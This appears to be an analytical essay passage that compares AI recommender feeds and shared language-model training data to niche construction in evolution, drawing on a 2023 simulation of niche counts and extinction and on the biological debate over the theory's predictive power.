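A farmer who clears a field soon learns whether it grows more food, whereas an engineer who changes a platform's ranking formula alters every user's surroundings at once and learns the results through measurements. The difference is one of degree, because users also shape their own surroundings by following accounts, and large towns have long had planners who shape other people's.

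A generation that inherits cleared land cannot quickly restore the forest, but a company can keep an exact copy of an old AI model and bring it back, as OpenAI did. Bringing back the old model does not undo the newer model's effects on readers and writers.

A practice that kills people tends to leave them with fewer descendants, so natural selection responds to the harm, even if slowly. A click score may never reflect such harm. In this respect, AI systems are closer to cultural practices such as footbinding, which can spread even though they hurt people. *Group Selection as a Safeguard Against AI Substitution* (2026) points out that AlphaGo, the Go program, learned in a well-defined setting and guided people towards strong strategies. In Go, the score is winning, which is also what players want, but a feed has no score that matches what its users want.

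There are fewer independent AI variants than the number of laboratories suggests. Baciak and colleagues list 15 leading laboratories in seven countries, but most build on the same basic design, and their language models can pick up each other's text from the web. Baciak and colleagues expect national models to diverge because governments give different weights to capability, trust, cost and local control, but they base this on a formula they have not yet calibrated against data. Pedreschi and colleagues say that a few companies own the main recommender systems, but give no figures for market share.

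Each person can also choose a wider variety of things while the population's choices become more alike. Suppose ten customers each buy a different book, and all ten then follow a recommender's suggestion to buy the same two bestsellers. Each customer now has three books, but two titles make up two-thirds of all sales. Pedreschi and colleagues report that recommendations based on what similar customers bought may have this kind of effect.

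A fast feedback loop can spread harm quickly, but it also lets a company test a remedy quickly. The loop becomes dangerous when the model changes much faster than anyone can assess it. The European Commission took nearly two years to reach its first preliminary finding on TikTok's addictive design. A company that retrained its model every week would do so about 100 times in that period.

People who change their environment sometimes bear the harm themselves. The yam farmers lost their own children to malaria, and the officials who ran city water systems could catch typhoid. A company is affected by the harm from its recommender only if users leave, staff object or a government fines it. Leonia's residents had even less influence over the navigation apps, since deleting an app would not stop the traffic. Human societies have also often harmed people who had little say, such as the girls whose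 parents bound their feet.

The yam farmers could not have traced malaria to their clearings. An AI platform can record every recommendation and what the user did next, so its engineers are much better placed to find a cause, though outsiders usually can't see these records. *The dynamics of cultural systems* (2026) argues that recommenders and generative AI automate the filtering of culture, and that designers and users have less control over them than over simpler, widely understood algorithms. This overstates the loss of control for some systems. Facebook's staff knew which part of the formula they wanted to weaken, but they held back because they had to protect the score.

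### What happens when there is nowhere else to go?

The number of separate environments a population lives in may affect whether it survives the changes it makes to them. In *Dynamics of niche construction in adaptable populations evolving in diverse environments*, Nisioti and Moulin-Frier (2023) simulated populations that lived in one niche or in many. Each niche is a place with a number called its *environmental state*. A higher state lets the niche hold more agents, but agents do well only if the state is close to the one they prefer.

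Agents inherit four traits, with small random changes:

- the state they prefer
- how far they can tolerate other states
- how quickly their traits mutate
- how much they raise or lower the state of a place where they reproduce

Half of the accumulated change to a place fades each generation. Nisioti and Moulin-Frier ran ten populations for each number of niches, with the same starting capacity in total:

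| Number of niches | Populations that died out |
|---|---|
| 1 | 10 of 10 |
| 20 | 4 of 10 |
| 50 | 3 of 10 |
| 100 | 2 of 10 |

In a single niche, the changes built up until the agents could no longer adapt. Half of these populations died out after raising the niche's state and half after lowering it. With many niches, agents could leave one they had spoiled and return once it had recovered. A reduction of 0.4 in its state would shrink to 0.05 after three generations without them.

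Nisioti and Moulin-Frier conclude that populations die out only when there is a single niche, but by their own counts some also died out with 20, 50 and 100 niches. The difference in extinctions between one niche and 20 is unlikely to be chance, because a gap that large would appear only about 1% of the time if the number of niches had no effect. The differences between 20, 50 and 100 niches could easily be chance.

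Having many niches also didn't keep the agents apart when they all competed on a single ranking of average fitness. With 100 niches, nine of the ten populations gathered in a narrow strip and moved together towards one edge of the map. When agents competed separately within each niche, the population remained more genetically varied and the niches became more different from each other.

A few global AI systems resemble the single niche in some respects, but the resemblance depends on the number of separate environments rather than the number of companies. Fifteen laboratories that train on the same web share an environment, and their models all add text to it. However, the laboratories can keep archives from before chatbots, and the simulated agents had nothing equivalent. Social media platforms are more like separate niches, because each has its own audience and an unhappy user can try another.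 But if every platform ranks posts by engagement, they may all move in the same direction, as the agents did under a single ranking.

The simulation is weak evidence about what would happen next. Its agents can't measure the damage, foresee it or agree to stop, because each agent's genes fix how much it changes a place, whatever state the place is in. People share a single ozone layer and still managed to protect it. Extinction is also a poor match for the harms of AI systems, since a feed can make its users miserable for years while the company that runs it thrives.

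### Can niche construction theory predict anything?

Some biologists doubt that niche construction explains anything that ordinary evolutionary theory can't. *The Niche Construction Perspective* (Scott-Phillips et al., 2014) sets out this dispute. Laland, a leading advocate of the theory, wrote the paper with four sceptics. Both sides agree that organisms change their surroundings and that this can affect how they evolve.

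The sceptics count something as an evolutionary process only if it changes how common genes are. They recognise natural selection, mutation, migration and *genetic drift*, which is change by chance. In their account, dairy farming made some genes more useful, as a change in the climate might have, and natural selection then made those genes more common. They argue that calling the farming an evolutionary process as well confuses the cause of a process with the process itself.

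Laland replies that dairy farming differs from a change in the climate because organisms use inherited or learned information to change their surroundings in particular directions, often for many generations, which systematically biases natural selection. Earlier selection can't adequately explain why people began dairy farming, so he thinks an account that treats it as background leaves out an important cause. He also credits niche construction theory with prompting useful research, including the models of momentum and hitchhiking. The sceptics answer that researchers could have reached the same results using ordinary evolutionary theory. Laland accepts this in principle but questions whether they would have done so.

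What to call a process matters less for AI. Everyone can agree that training and copying change a model, and that auto-induced distributional shift changes the data they operate on.

The sceptics' objection about prediction is more serious. Natural selection leads biologists to expect organisms that look designed to pass on their genes. Niche construction can raise or lower fitness, so the sceptics think it supports no comparable prediction. They also complain that the definition of niche construction is broad enough to cover everything an organism does. Laland concedes that the theory makes no general formal prediction about adaptation yet, though he thinks one is feasible. He expects niche construction to benefit the constructor on average in the short term, because selection or learning would eliminate activities that usually did harm. The sceptics see no reason to expect this, and note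 that competing parasites can extract so much from a host that they kill it sooner.

Even if Laland is right, we can't infer from his expectation whether AI harms will be corrected. If a recommender is like the beaver, we would expect it to usually score better in the world it has changed. If it is like the dam, we would expect the company to usually benefit at first. Users may or may not be better off in either case, and Laland warns that activities with immediate benefits can do harm as their effects build up over generations.

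A theory that allows for both repair and runaway change can predict which will occur only if researchers add facts about a particular case. The model of the invented village could show when the protective trait would stop spreading because it specified how long the water would last. For a feed, researchers would need to know whether the people it harms watch less as a result. If they do, a system trained on long-term watch time should learn to show less of the harmful material. If they watch just as much, that training gives it no such incentive to change. An experiment could disprove either prediction, but not the bare claim that a feed constructs a niche.
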